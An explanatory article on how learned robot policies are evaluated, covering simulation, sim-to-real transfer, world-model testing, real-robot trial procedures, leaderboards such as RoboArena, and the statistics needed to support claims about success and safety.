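# Testing robot policies before deployment: simulation, sim-to-real transfer and real-world trials

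## What is a robot policy, and what does it mean to evaluate one?

A robot policy is a program that turns a robot's observations into actions. For decades, the typical factory robot repeated the same motion all day, running a program that an engineer had written by hand. To make a learned policy, people record many examples of a robot doing a task, usually while an operator steers it by remote control, and train a neural network to produce similar motions from camera images. No one writes rules for handling particular objects, such as mugs, so no one can read the program to find out what it will do with an unfamiliar mug. Evaluating a policy means running it under known conditions, recording what happens, and inferring how it will behave where people intend to use it.

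A generalist policy is a single policy meant to do many tasks in many places, where a written or spoken instruction selects the task. Most are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers make by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further until it outputs robot motion. Other policies start from a model that generates video, as Ai, Amin and colleagues note in *π0.7* (2026), their account of a generalist policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The breadth of these policies makes them attractive but also hard to test, because no list covers everything that people might ask of them.

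### One mug, one sink

In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) gave a two-armed robot on wheels the instruction "put mug in sink". They use the name SimVLA for both the policy and its training method. The policy receives the instruction, images from a front camera and a camera on each wrist, and the robot's readings of its own position. For each time step, it returns 23 numbers that give the position and orientation of each hand, the opening of each gripper, and the speed and turn of the base. It returns 50 steps at once, a short run of motions that engineers call an action chunk.

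Robots often carry out only the beginning of a chunk. π0.7 also predicts 50 steps, but Ai and colleagues have the robot execute just 15 or 25 of them before the next prediction. Most of their robots run at 50 steps a second, so the policy receives a new image of the kitchen every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. By then the scene has changed, partly because of the robot. For example, the gripper may have bumped the mug and turned its handle to the wall. The next prediction starts from an image of the turned mug, and this repeats for hundreds of predictions, until the mug is in the sink or time runs out.

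Some policies produce text before they predict motion. In *π0.5* (2025), Black, Brown and colleagues describe a policy that takes an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink", generates a smaller one ("pick up the cup"), and then predicts the motion for it. Simple controllers then move each joint towards its commanded target. There is no separate path planning or collision detection, so no later step corrects the policy if it misjudges where the tap is.

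### Why recordings are not enough

Developers train most of these policies by imitation. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to maximise the average of

log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_t, ℓ),

where o_t is what the robot observes at time t, ℓ is the instruction, and a_{t:t+H} is the run of H actions that the demonstrator took next. This suggests a cheap test. Keep some demonstrations out of training, show the policy each recorded moment, and measure how far its actions fall from the operator's.

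Such a test is open loop because the recording continues as the operator made it, whatever the policy outputs. (A robot that replays a stored sequence of actions without using its cameras is also running open loop.) In a closed-loop test, as in a real kitchen, each action affects the policy's next observation. Suppose the policy sends the gripper a centimetre too far left. The open-loop test counts this as a small error, and the next frame still shows the operator's gripper in the right place. In a kitchen, the gripper would knock the mug askew, creating a scene that appears in no demonstration, where the policy's next error is likely to be larger.

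*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes this with a simple model. At each step the robot errs with probability ε, and every error raises that probability by a fixed amount k until it reaches 1. If ε starts at 1 per cent and k is one percentage point, the robot makes 99 errors in about 520 steps, on average, and then errs at every step. On recorded data, where the error rate stays at 1 per cent, the same policy would make about five errors in 520 steps. Real policies can do better than the model predicts because some recover from errors, for example by retrying a missed grasp, but an open-loop score can't measure recovery either.

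*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on a cheap robot arm that picks a green ball from between two red ones and drops it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, scored 82 trained versions on 25 demonstrations kept out of training, and then ran 930 attempts on the real arm. The policy with the lowest error on the recordings succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, usually failing because the arm never moved. Demonstrations often begin with a pause before the operator starts, when the correct action is to hold still, so a policy that would hold still forever scores well on those frames. The operator always started eventually, so no recording shows an arm that fails to start. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70, an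 improvement that the recorded-data scores had not predicted.

This result comes from one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations had, and the ranking is upside down partly because different policies were scored over different lengths of future motion. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were both scored over 50 steps, and after 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), yet they succeeded in 38 and 73 per cent of attempts. In attempts where the arm started, they succeeded 71 and 73 per cent of the time. The recordings were a fair guide to performance apart from failures to start, which they could not contain.

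Other evidence gives more support to evaluating policies on recorded data. Across 50 policies in simulated kitchens, *WorldToken* (2026) reports that policies with lower action error generally had higher closed-loop success, and that both measures improved in all ten matched comparisons when the training set nearly tripled. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports that error and success agreed almost perfectly when only the length of training varied, but that error ranked policies in the wrong order when the amount of data varied. Counting errors only at the critical moments of a task improved the agreement. Error and success are therefore related, but lower error doesn't reliably mean higher success. Cowling would still use recorded data to decide when to stop training and to catch broken runs, which seems right.

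Even a small closed-loop check can be useful. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) describes a policy its developers had shrunk from 12 layers to 8. The smaller version matched the original on 600 held-out recordings, but in 24 closed-loop attempts in a simulator, it grasped the object 11 times, compared with 20 for the original.

### Rollouts, success rates and unfamiliar kitchens

A rollout is one attempt at a task from start to end, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. Baik and Lee gave each mug rollout a score of 0 if the robot failed to grasp the mug, 1 if it grasped the mug but failed to put it in the sink, and 2 if it succeeded. They compared SimVLA, which had learned only from simulated data, with a version of π0.5 that they had trained further on 200 real demonstrations of the task in a mock kitchen.

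| Where the robot tried to put the mug in the sink | π0.5 with 200 real demonstrations | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, as in the demonstrations | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Same kitchen, objects and furniture moved | 5 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Same kitchen, new backgrounds and lighting | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Pantry | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Real home | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The middle column shows distribution shift, a difference between the test conditions and those in the training data. Anyone who had tested only in the mock kitchen would have picked the π0.5 version and deployed a policy that never completed the task in people's homes.

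In simulated kitchens that it had not seen in training, SimVLA put the mug in the sink in 76 per cent of 50 rollouts, far more often than in the mock kitchen or the pantry. The reality gap is the set of differences between a simulated world and the real one that change a policy's behaviour. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, trace it to contact physics, visual appearance and the way the surroundings behave, and cite drops in performance as high as 24 to 30 per cent. Baik and Lee's simulated kitchens were not copies of their real rooms, so the fall from 76 per cent combines the reality gap with ordinary differences between rooms. To separate the two, a tester needs paired trials, in which the same policy runs once in the real world and once in simulation from matched starting conditions.

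The 0-1-2 score doesn't account for whether the mug hit the tap on its way in, so a chipped mug in the sink counts as a success. The safe success rate counts only rollouts that complete the task without causing damage or breaking a stated safety rule, and it can be much lower than the overall success rate.

### Three places to test

In a real-robot trial, the physics is right by definition. But these trials are slow, because someone has to watch each rollout and put the objects back afterwards. Some hazards are also too dangerous to stage. Baik and Lee's comparison took 2,120 real rollouts over five tasks. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes real trials as having lower throughput but higher external validity, meaning that their results carry over better to actual use.

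A physics simulator computes motion and contact from equations and renders what the cameras would see. It resets instantly and can run many simulations in parallel. Baik and Lee ran 4,096 simulated robots this way to match the simulated joints to the real ones. But someone has to build every mug, tap and cupboard, and soft objects and people are hard to simulate accurately. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) that making the images look real enough for a policy trained on real camera images can take months of expert work.

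Their alternative is a world model, a learned model that predicts future observations from the current ones and the robot's actions. The policy receives an image and outputs a motion, the world model generates video of what the cameras would show during that motion, and the policy then acts on the generated images. This closes the loop without a robot or hand-written equations of contact. Choromanski and colleagues compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The world model ranked the versions in nearly the right order but underestimated their success rates. Each rollout lasted only eight seconds, and in one rollout an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

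People also use simulators to train policies, which is easy to confuse with testing them. Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in simulation and running it on a real robot, as with SimVLA. In real-to-sim evaluation, the policy has learned from real data and the tester runs it in a simulated copy of real scenes. A simulator can be good enough for one of these uses and not the other. For training, Baik and Lee drew each object's mass at random between 0.1 and 0.5 kilograms and also varied its friction, so that the policy could handle different mugs. A test has to predict how the policy will do with particular mugs, and its average score across randomly generated ones may be a poor prediction. A policy can also work in real kitchens without its simulated scores having been accurate, and SimVLA worked in the pantry but with a success rate of 40 per cent.

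### Four uses of a test

The easiest use of a test is choosing which checkpoint (a version of the policy saved during training) to keep. The test only has to rank the checkpoints correctly, so it can be too harsh as long as it is about equally harsh on all of them. The Google DeepMind world model did well by that standard.

Estimating a success rate requires calibration, meaning that the rate itself must be accurate, whereas ranking policies only requires getting their order right. A test that is equally harsh on every policy can rank them correctly but will underestimate how often they succeed. That matters to someone deciding whether to put a robot in a canteen, who wants to know whether it will deliver nine mugs in ten or six. The estimate also holds only for the mix of rooms, mugs and lighting used in the test. For example, the score of 15 out of 20 was accurate for the mock kitchen but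 useless for predicting success in the home. This limit is one reason engineers write down an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work.

To diagnose failures, a test has to make the policy fail in the same ways and for the same reasons as it would in deployment, and an accurate success rate doesn't guarantee that. Baik and Lee report average progress as well as successes, and from the two together one can work out how the π0.5 version failed. In the familiar kitchen, it missed the grasp five times and never lost a mug after grasping it. With the furniture moved, it missed the grasp seven times and failed to deliver a grasped mug eight times. With new backgrounds and lighting, it missed the grasp ten times and failed to deliver a grasped mug twice. In the real home, it picked up the mug in seven of ten rollouts but never got it into the sink. Moving the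 furniture mostly affected delivery, while changing the look of the room mostly affected grasping, and an engineer would fix these problems differently. A simulator that made the mug too slippery and the sink too easy to reach might match the overall success rate but lead the engineer to work on the wrong problem.

A hint of a failure is much easier to get than a diagnosis. In the generated videos, Choromanski and colleagues saw a policy reach for a familiar banana when told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush. Such a hint is useful even from a simulator of doubtful accuracy, because a few real trials can check it.

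The hardest use of evaluation is bounding the rate of harm, which means showing that the robot will break something or hurt someone less often than a stated rate. The test must accurately reproduce the details that determine whether harm occurs, such as how hard the mug hits the tap. It must also include the unusual conditions in which harm happens and run long enough for rare events to appear. A policy that breaks a mug in one of every 50 rollouts, on average, will get through 20 rollouts without breaking anything about two times in three.

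Searching for hazards is useful for showing that they exist, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. Given the request "Quick, grab the red block!", one of the Google DeepMind policies moved its gripper into contact with a person's hand in the generated video, and did the same when the team rebuilt the scene with real props. These results don't establish whether the contact happens once in ten requests or once in ten thousand. A search that found nothing would not have put an upper limit on the rate either.

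## Why are trials on real robots slow, costly and hard to repeat?

People set up, watch, score and reset each real trial. This slows the trial down, and how they do these jobs can also change the result. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) gives an unusually full account of this work. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 controlled real-world trials for the paper.

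### One trial, step by step

In the longest of the Toyota tasks, two robot arms core an apple, halve it, slice one of the halves, wipe the knife and put it away. Before the robot moves, an operator has to recreate a chosen starting arrangement. A screen shows the live camera image laid over a picture of that arrangement, and the operator shifts the objects until the two images match. This works well for things lying flat on the table, but the overlay distorts tall objects, which confuses operators. Sometimes they misplace an object, forget one or use a similar one by mistake.

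The robot then runs for up to three minutes. The operator watches throughout and stops it when it has succeeded, is behaving dangerously, or has made no progress for a while. The operator also answers 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot cored the apple and whether it sheathed the knife. The share of yes answers is the score for partial progress.

The scene then has to be reset. The apple is now in pieces, so the next trial needs a new one. Barreiros and colleagues found scenes hardest to set up when they involved many objects, soft objects, messy materials such as food and liquids, or irreversible actions. The robots also need maintenance, and the Toyota team recalibrated theirs every week.

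*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluating OpenVLA, an openly released generalist policy, took more than 2,500 rollouts and more than 100 hours of labour, or roughly two and a half minutes per rollout, on four robot set-ups at three institutions. The acknowledgements of a later Toyota paper, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026), name five people for checking the quality of evaluations and three for running them and collecting data. Roughly 60 teams entered a household-robot competition at Meta, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a roboticist who helped run it. The organisers briefly tested three of them in the real world, on a robot that cost $25,000.

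The cost of real trials also discourages people from repeating them when they have reason to. After finishing their trials, the Toyota team found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. They judged a second round of real trials too expensive, so the published real-world scores come from the model trained with the error. They checked the error's effect in a smaller simulated experiment instead. It made little difference under ordinary conditions, but the corrected model did better under altered ones.

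### Why the same policy gets different scores

Small differences in where the objects start can affect the success rate more than the choice of policy. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, five times each. The policies succeeded in 72 and 80 per cent of trials overall, but both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who happened to use the easy arrangements for one policy and the hard ones for the other would have measured a large difference that had nothing to do with the policies.

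Results also depend on the room. The same team retested one of these policies after someone had reorganised the lab. The policy had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four of the shirts' starting arrangements. It now failed all 8 attempts from those arrangements, including 4 from arrangements where it had never failed. Because the shirts started in the same places, the team could suspect the surroundings. Yang and colleagues cite falls of 30 to 50 per cent in success when lighting and camera position change, and warn that even a small shift of the camera can seriously harm performance. This makes it hard to reproduce a test in another laboratory. Even within Toyota's fleet, camera and arm setups differed noticeably between robots.

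Hardware also changes during a test. Zhou and colleagues ran one policy on a drawer-opening task 450 times over about 11 hours. Its success rate stayed within about 10 percentage points for the first 350 attempts, but began to fall after about eight hours. They blamed overheating motors in the robot arm, which costs less than $3,500. They now rest the arm for 20 minutes every six hours. A tester who ran one policy in the morning and another in the evening could have wrongly concluded that the second policy was worse, when the motors had overheated.

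Results also depend on the people running and scoring the trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes how three of its authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down on the table and tip it over. Two called it a failure and the third a success. The decision about when to stop a rollout matters just as much. Toyota's operators let the robot keep trying, and a policy trained only to turn a mug the right way up succeeded in 84 per cent of its real rollouts. When the team cut off the same recordings at the time limit used in simulation, the figure fell to 46 per cent.

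An operator who knows which policy is running and hopes it will win can unintentionally help it by placing a mug a little closer to the robot, waiting a little longer before ending the trial, or counting an unclear result as a success.

### Blind trials in random order

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing a detailed definition of success before the test. The person who designed the behaviour should write it and somebody else should apply it, because a second person is more likely to notice what the definition leaves out. Policies should be alternated within one session, from matched starting arrangements, and the evaluator shouldn't know which policy is running. The people who recorded the demonstrations shouldn't be evaluators, because they have learned how to arrange a scene so that the robot does well.

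They also want evaluators to record more than success. Two of their policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts, which looks like a tie. But one mostly failed by missing or dropping the bar, while the other picked it up every time and sometimes took it to the wrong place. (Neither score counted a collision with another object as a failure, so these are not safe success rates.)

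The Toyota study followed most of this advice on a large scale. It tested whether a "large behavior model", a policy trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, does better than a policy trained on a single task. For each starting arrangement, the evaluator ran every policy once, in random order and without knowing which was which, and restored the arrangement after each run. The evaluator finished all the policies on one arrangement before starting the next, so that poor afternoon light, for example, would affect them all. Each policy got 50 rollouts per task and condition.

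| Real-world task, ordinary conditions | Trained on this task only | Trained on many tasks | Trained on many tasks, then on this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the centre of the table | 44% | 20% | 82% |
| Turn a mug the right way up | 84% | 56% | 88% |

The broad training helped when it was followed by further training on the particular task. The kiwi result is clear, but the gap between 84 and 88 per cent for the mug is only two rollouts out of 50, which could easily be luck. Barreiros and colleagues say they could detect many of their effects only because they ran more trials than usual, and warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

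A separate group checked the scoring of about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 rollouts, some of them from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the operators about success in 2.3 per cent of cases and about the individual questions in 6.3 per cent. When the questions are specific, then, disagreement between scorers looks like a minor problem compared with reorganising the lab. Blinding is harder to check, because some policies behave in recognisable ways, such as pausing before they start, and an experienced evaluator might guess which one is running.

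### RoboArena: many laboratories, no standard scene

Matching scenes this carefully limits a test to a few tasks in a few places, so it is a poor way to test a generalist policy. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities instead chose their own tasks and surroundings, all using the same type of robot arm. A central server assigned each evaluator two unnamed policies to run one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, so the scene had to stay the same only for those two rollouts. The evaluator scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, stated which one was better and explained why.

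To turn such preferences into a ranking, the simplest method gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Policies of equal ability each win half the time, and a lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning. A computer then finds the abilities that best fit the recorded preferences. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, rest on the same idea. But the formula takes no account of the task, and a very easy or very hard one reveals little about which policy is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into hidden types of task t:

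P(A beats B) = Σ_t ν_t · σ(θ_A + ψ_{A,t} − τ_t) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_{B,t} − τ_t)].

Here ν_t is how common a type of task is, τ_t is its difficulty, and ψ is a policy's particular strength or weakness at it. Each term multiplies the chance that A succeeds at the task by the chance that B fails. The method estimates all these numbers from the preferences alone.

The team collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To produce a reference ranking, they also had the evaluators run the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 rollouts in total, and ranked all seven by average progress. π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, was the strongest. The rankings from pairwise preferences matched the reference more closely than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The pairwise method had somewhat of an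 advantage because its tasks and scenes were also used for the reference, while the conventional test used others. Still, the result is good evidence that 17 fixed tasks can misrepresent how policies compare across the much wider range of tasks that people choose for themselves.

RoboArena is poorly suited to testing the effect of lighting alone, because every scene is different. It also depends on volunteers. Laboratories earn a credit for each comparison they run and spend it on comparisons of their own policies. Atreya and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had not studied what dishonest evaluators could do.

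That became a practical problem in 2026. In June, Karl Pertsch, one of RoboArena's creators, reported evidence of manipulation over the previous few weeks, some of which other roboticists had flagged. He said the maintainers had taken steps to protect the benchmark (Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). According to the essay on leaderboards, some teams had volunteered as evaluators but often failed to complete their assigned comparisons. Missing comparisons can distort a ranking if evaluators tend to abandon those going badly for a policy they favour. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons.

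At the time of the essay, DreamZero, a policy built on a world model, was near the top. A policy from the Chinese start-up Spirit was competing for first place, though on the basis of few comparisons. Evaluators had many more policies than they could test thoroughly, and according to the essay, there was no clear winner across robot leaderboards. Researchers still use RoboArena as a reference. *MESA* (November 2026), for example, checked a new simulated benchmark against RoboArena's ratings. π0.5 and π0-FAST were the strongest of the methods compared.

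Other real-robot leaderboards have controlled test conditions more tightly. *RoboDojo* (2026) tests policies under standardised physical conditions on several types of robot. In October 2026, the company Artificial Analysis previewed a benchmark on robot arms in its own laboratory, but the humanoid it used a month later, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), was simulated.

### AutoEval: robots that reset their own scenes

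Zhou and colleagues instead tried to remove the operator with AutoEval, a system that runs a policy, judges the result and restores the scene without help. To judge success, they train a vision-language model to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" The training uses about 1,000 images of finished and unfinished tasks, which take less than ten minutes to collect. To restore the scene, they train a second policy on about 100 demonstrations of someone undoing the task by remote control. If an object falls out of reach or the motors keep failing, the system messages a person on call. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work.

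The team tested six policies on five tasks, such as closing a drawer, moving a toy eggplant and folding a cloth, with 50 rollouts of each policy on each task. The success rates AutoEval measured closely followed those from trials run by people, with an average correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. In one 24-hour run, it completed about 850 rollouts and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a person would have needed about 16 hours for the same trials, and that AutoEval saved over 99 per cent of that time. Their figure allows one minute for each intervention and leaves out set-up and the burden of being on call, but the saving would still be large if these were included.

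Automatic scoring makes errors. When the team checked 50 eggplant rollouts, they found three that the system had wrongly counted as successes. The approach also suits tasks that a robot can undo, which excludes cutting up an apple. At the extreme, Armnet, a public service that tests submitted policies on a real arm, has the robot push a button that springs back by itself.

### Harm and repetition

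Real trials give the most direct evidence of how a policy behaves, but the people who run them have good reasons to prevent harmful behavior or exclude it from the results. Toyota's operators stop a robot that behaves dangerously, so nobody learns how the rollout would have ended. For tests in unfamiliar conditions, Toyota also chose conditions that were easy to set up and avoided those in which too many attempts would fail, because such failures reveal little about which policy is better. RoboArena has a trained evaluator try each new policy, ready to intervene, before other laboratories receive it. AutoEval keeps the arm inside a fixed boundary. If the arm hits something hard enough to make a motor fail, the system repeats the rollout and leaves the failed one out of the score. This is reasonable for measuring how well a policy moves eggplants, but measuring how often the robot hits things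 would require the discarded rollouts.

Some tests are too dangerous to run on a real robot, such as putting a child's hand in its path 50 times to see what happens. Others can destroy the objects they use, as when testers measure how often a robot breaks glasses.

Real trials are also too slow to guide training from day to day. Comparing ten checkpoints on five tasks, with 50 rollouts per checkpoint on each task, takes 2,500 rollouts. That is about as many as the whole OpenVLA evaluation, and a developer would need to repeat them after the next change to the training data. A single AutoEval station would need about three days to run them at the pace of its 24-hour run. Training the same policy twice can also produce one good version and one bad one, but Barreiros and colleagues did not measure this variation because doing so properly would have been very expensive. They did most of their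 testing in simulation, with more than 47,000 rollouts, about 26 for every real one.

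## How many trials does a claim about success or safety need?

Suppose policy A puts a mug in the sink in 18 of 20 trials and policy B in 14 of 20. A looks clearly better, but another 20 trials of each would probably give different numbers. Statisticians treat a trial as the flip of a biased coin. The policy has a fixed, unknown chance p of succeeding, and no trial affects any other. The probability of exactly k successes in n trials is then

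P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k).

A policy with a true success rate of 80% will score 18 or more out of 20 about one time in five, and 14 or fewer about one time in five. Two policies that score 18 and 14 could therefore be equally good.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval gives the values of p that fit a result reasonably well. The observed success rate p̂ typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is called the standard error. The Wilson interval, a common choice for small samples, keeps every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors. Solving for p gives the two limits, in the form that *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot training experiments:

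[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Across many experiments, about 95 per cent of intervals computed this way will contain the true rate. The interval runs from 70 to 97 per cent for policy A and from 48 to 85 per cent for policy B, so the two overlap between 70 and 85 per cent.

Two intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test finds a difference, so overlap alone can't show whether the policies differ. A direct test here assumes that the policies are equally good, so that the eight failures fall at random among the 40 trials. A would then get two or fewer of them about 12 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a worked example by Kress-Gazit and colleagues with a similar result. With 20 trials per policy, an 18-point gap still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance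 that the lower-scoring policy is really the better one.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many trials. An observed rate of 70 per cent gives an interval of 40 to 89 per cent after 10 trials and 60 to 78 per cent after 100. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 rollouts per task to separate policies less than 10 points apart. That minimum looks optimistic, because *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that it takes about 356 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent. By the same formula, telling 70 from 90 per cent takes about 62 trials of each.

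All these figures assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, has the robot do a series of jobs without resetting the scene, so one misplaced part can spoil several later jobs. Counting each job as a separate trial would make the interval too narrow, so it is safer to count each whole run as one trial. Similarly, 50 rollouts with one unfamiliar mug are good evidence about that mug but poor evidence about others. As *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out, a claim about new objects depends on how many objects the tester tried.

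### Peeking, and tests that allow it

If 20 trials are inconclusive, running 10 more and testing again raises the chance of a false positive. A standard test has a 5 per cent false-positive rate only if the tester applies it once, after a number of trials chosen beforehand. Even when two policies are equally good, the lead swings back and forth, so a tester who keeps checking and stops at the first impressive lead is more likely to mistake a chance swing for a real difference. Five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false finding from 5 to about 14 per cent, and ten raise it to about 19.

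*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP, which lets the tester compare two policies after every pair of trials. The tester first sets the maximum number of trials, say 50 per policy, and the highest acceptable chance of a false finding, say 5 per cent. Before the trials begin, a computer works out for every possible score whether to declare one policy better, declare the other better, or continue.

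To do this, STEP spreads the 5 per cent evenly over the 50 steps, so the allowance grows by 0.1 of a percentage point at each step. The computer turns as many scores as it can into stopping points without exceeding the allowance so far. It checks this limit for about 100 success rates that two equally good policies might share. Lopsided scores use little of the allowance, because equally good policies rarely produce them. If the trials run out before the score reaches a stopping point, STEP gives no verdict.

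| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy or condition | Where STEP would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late checkpoints, folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
| One policy with unfamiliar and familiar towel and mug | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
| Octo and OpenVLA, putting a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | No verdict |
| Two sizes of Octo, putting an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
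| Two sizes of Octo, stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The ranges cover results with the maximum set at 50, 200 or 500 trials, a choice that made little difference. The simulated comparisons used a stricter error limit of 1 per cent. For the carrot, Snyder and colleagues estimate that an 80 per cent chance of confirming a gap that size would require about 500 trials of each policy.

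The paper reports a saving of up to 32 per cent over older sequential tests. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while the two older methods needed 554 and 578. The team found these stopping points by replaying finished trials. They had run 1,500 per policy, so STEP needed about three quarters fewer trials than a fixed plan of that size, but someone who had correctly guessed the gaps between the policies would have planned fewer. The towel result rests on five starting arrangements, each repeated ten times, so it is strong evidence about those five.

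STEP counts only success and failure. A successor uses partial credit, such as the share of a task completed, and works like a series of bets. In Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ (r_new − r_old),

where r is each policy's score from 0 to 1 and ξ, also between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence at the 5 per cent level, however often the tester looks. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight clear wins in a row would be enough. The method needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests. But it compares average progress, and a policy can make more progress on average while finishing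 the task less often.

Ranking many policies gives more chances to mistake luck for a real difference. Seven policies make 21 pairs, each tested at the 5 per cent level. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by 21, which greatly increases the number of trials needed. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) instead take each settled pair's share of the 5 per cent and pass it to the undecided pairs. On data from RoboArena and Toyota, this cut hardware trials by up to half compared with other rigorous methods. They also found that the simple formula behind many preference rankings, which gives each policy one ability score, tends to produce a definite order even when there are too few data to support one.

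### The rule of three

Harm is harder to measure because a fairly safe robot gives the tester almost nothing to count. Suppose a robot gets through n trials without breaking anything. If its true chance of breaking something is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

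(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. None of the series they examined reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The rule is close even for 20 trials, where it gives 15 per cent and the exact answer is 14, so a robot that breaks nothing in 20 trials might still break something in one trial out of seven.

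| Harm rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials if one failure occurs | Time for the failure-free trials, at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 100,000 hours |

One breakage in 10,000 trials isn't a demanding standard. At that rate, a canteen robot that moved 100 mugs a day would break one about every 100 days. But showing that a robot meets the standard takes 30,000 trials without a breakage, which is 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days, not counting the time to reset the scene. A robot that breaks exactly one mug in 10,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test. To have an 80 per cent chance, its breakage rate would have to be about 13 times lower than the standard.

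Some statisticians think the rule wastes information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for starting with a stated belief about the risk, based on what is already known, and updating it with the trial results. For a robot, this prior knowledge might include the record of similar machines or the greatest force its gripper can exert. However, with no failures to count, the result depends heavily on the starting belief. Two standard ways of expressing near-ignorance give upper limits of about 3/n and 1.9/n from the same n trials without a failure. A developer with an optimistic starting belief could claim a much lower limit, so anyone relying on the result would need to see the evidence for that belief.

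### The same arithmetic for cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

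That is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, which the same fleet would need roughly 500 years to drive. Less serious harm is much easier to bound. For reported injuries, the failure-free distance falls to 3.9 million miles, about two months of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety before the cars go on sale by test-driving alone.

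Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered the first of these distances, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected under its benchmark for human drivers. A difference this large can be detected over far fewer miles than a 20 per cent one, and serious injuries provide more data because they are more common than deaths. There is still little evidence on deaths alone, since only about three would be expected over that distance at the 2013 national rate.

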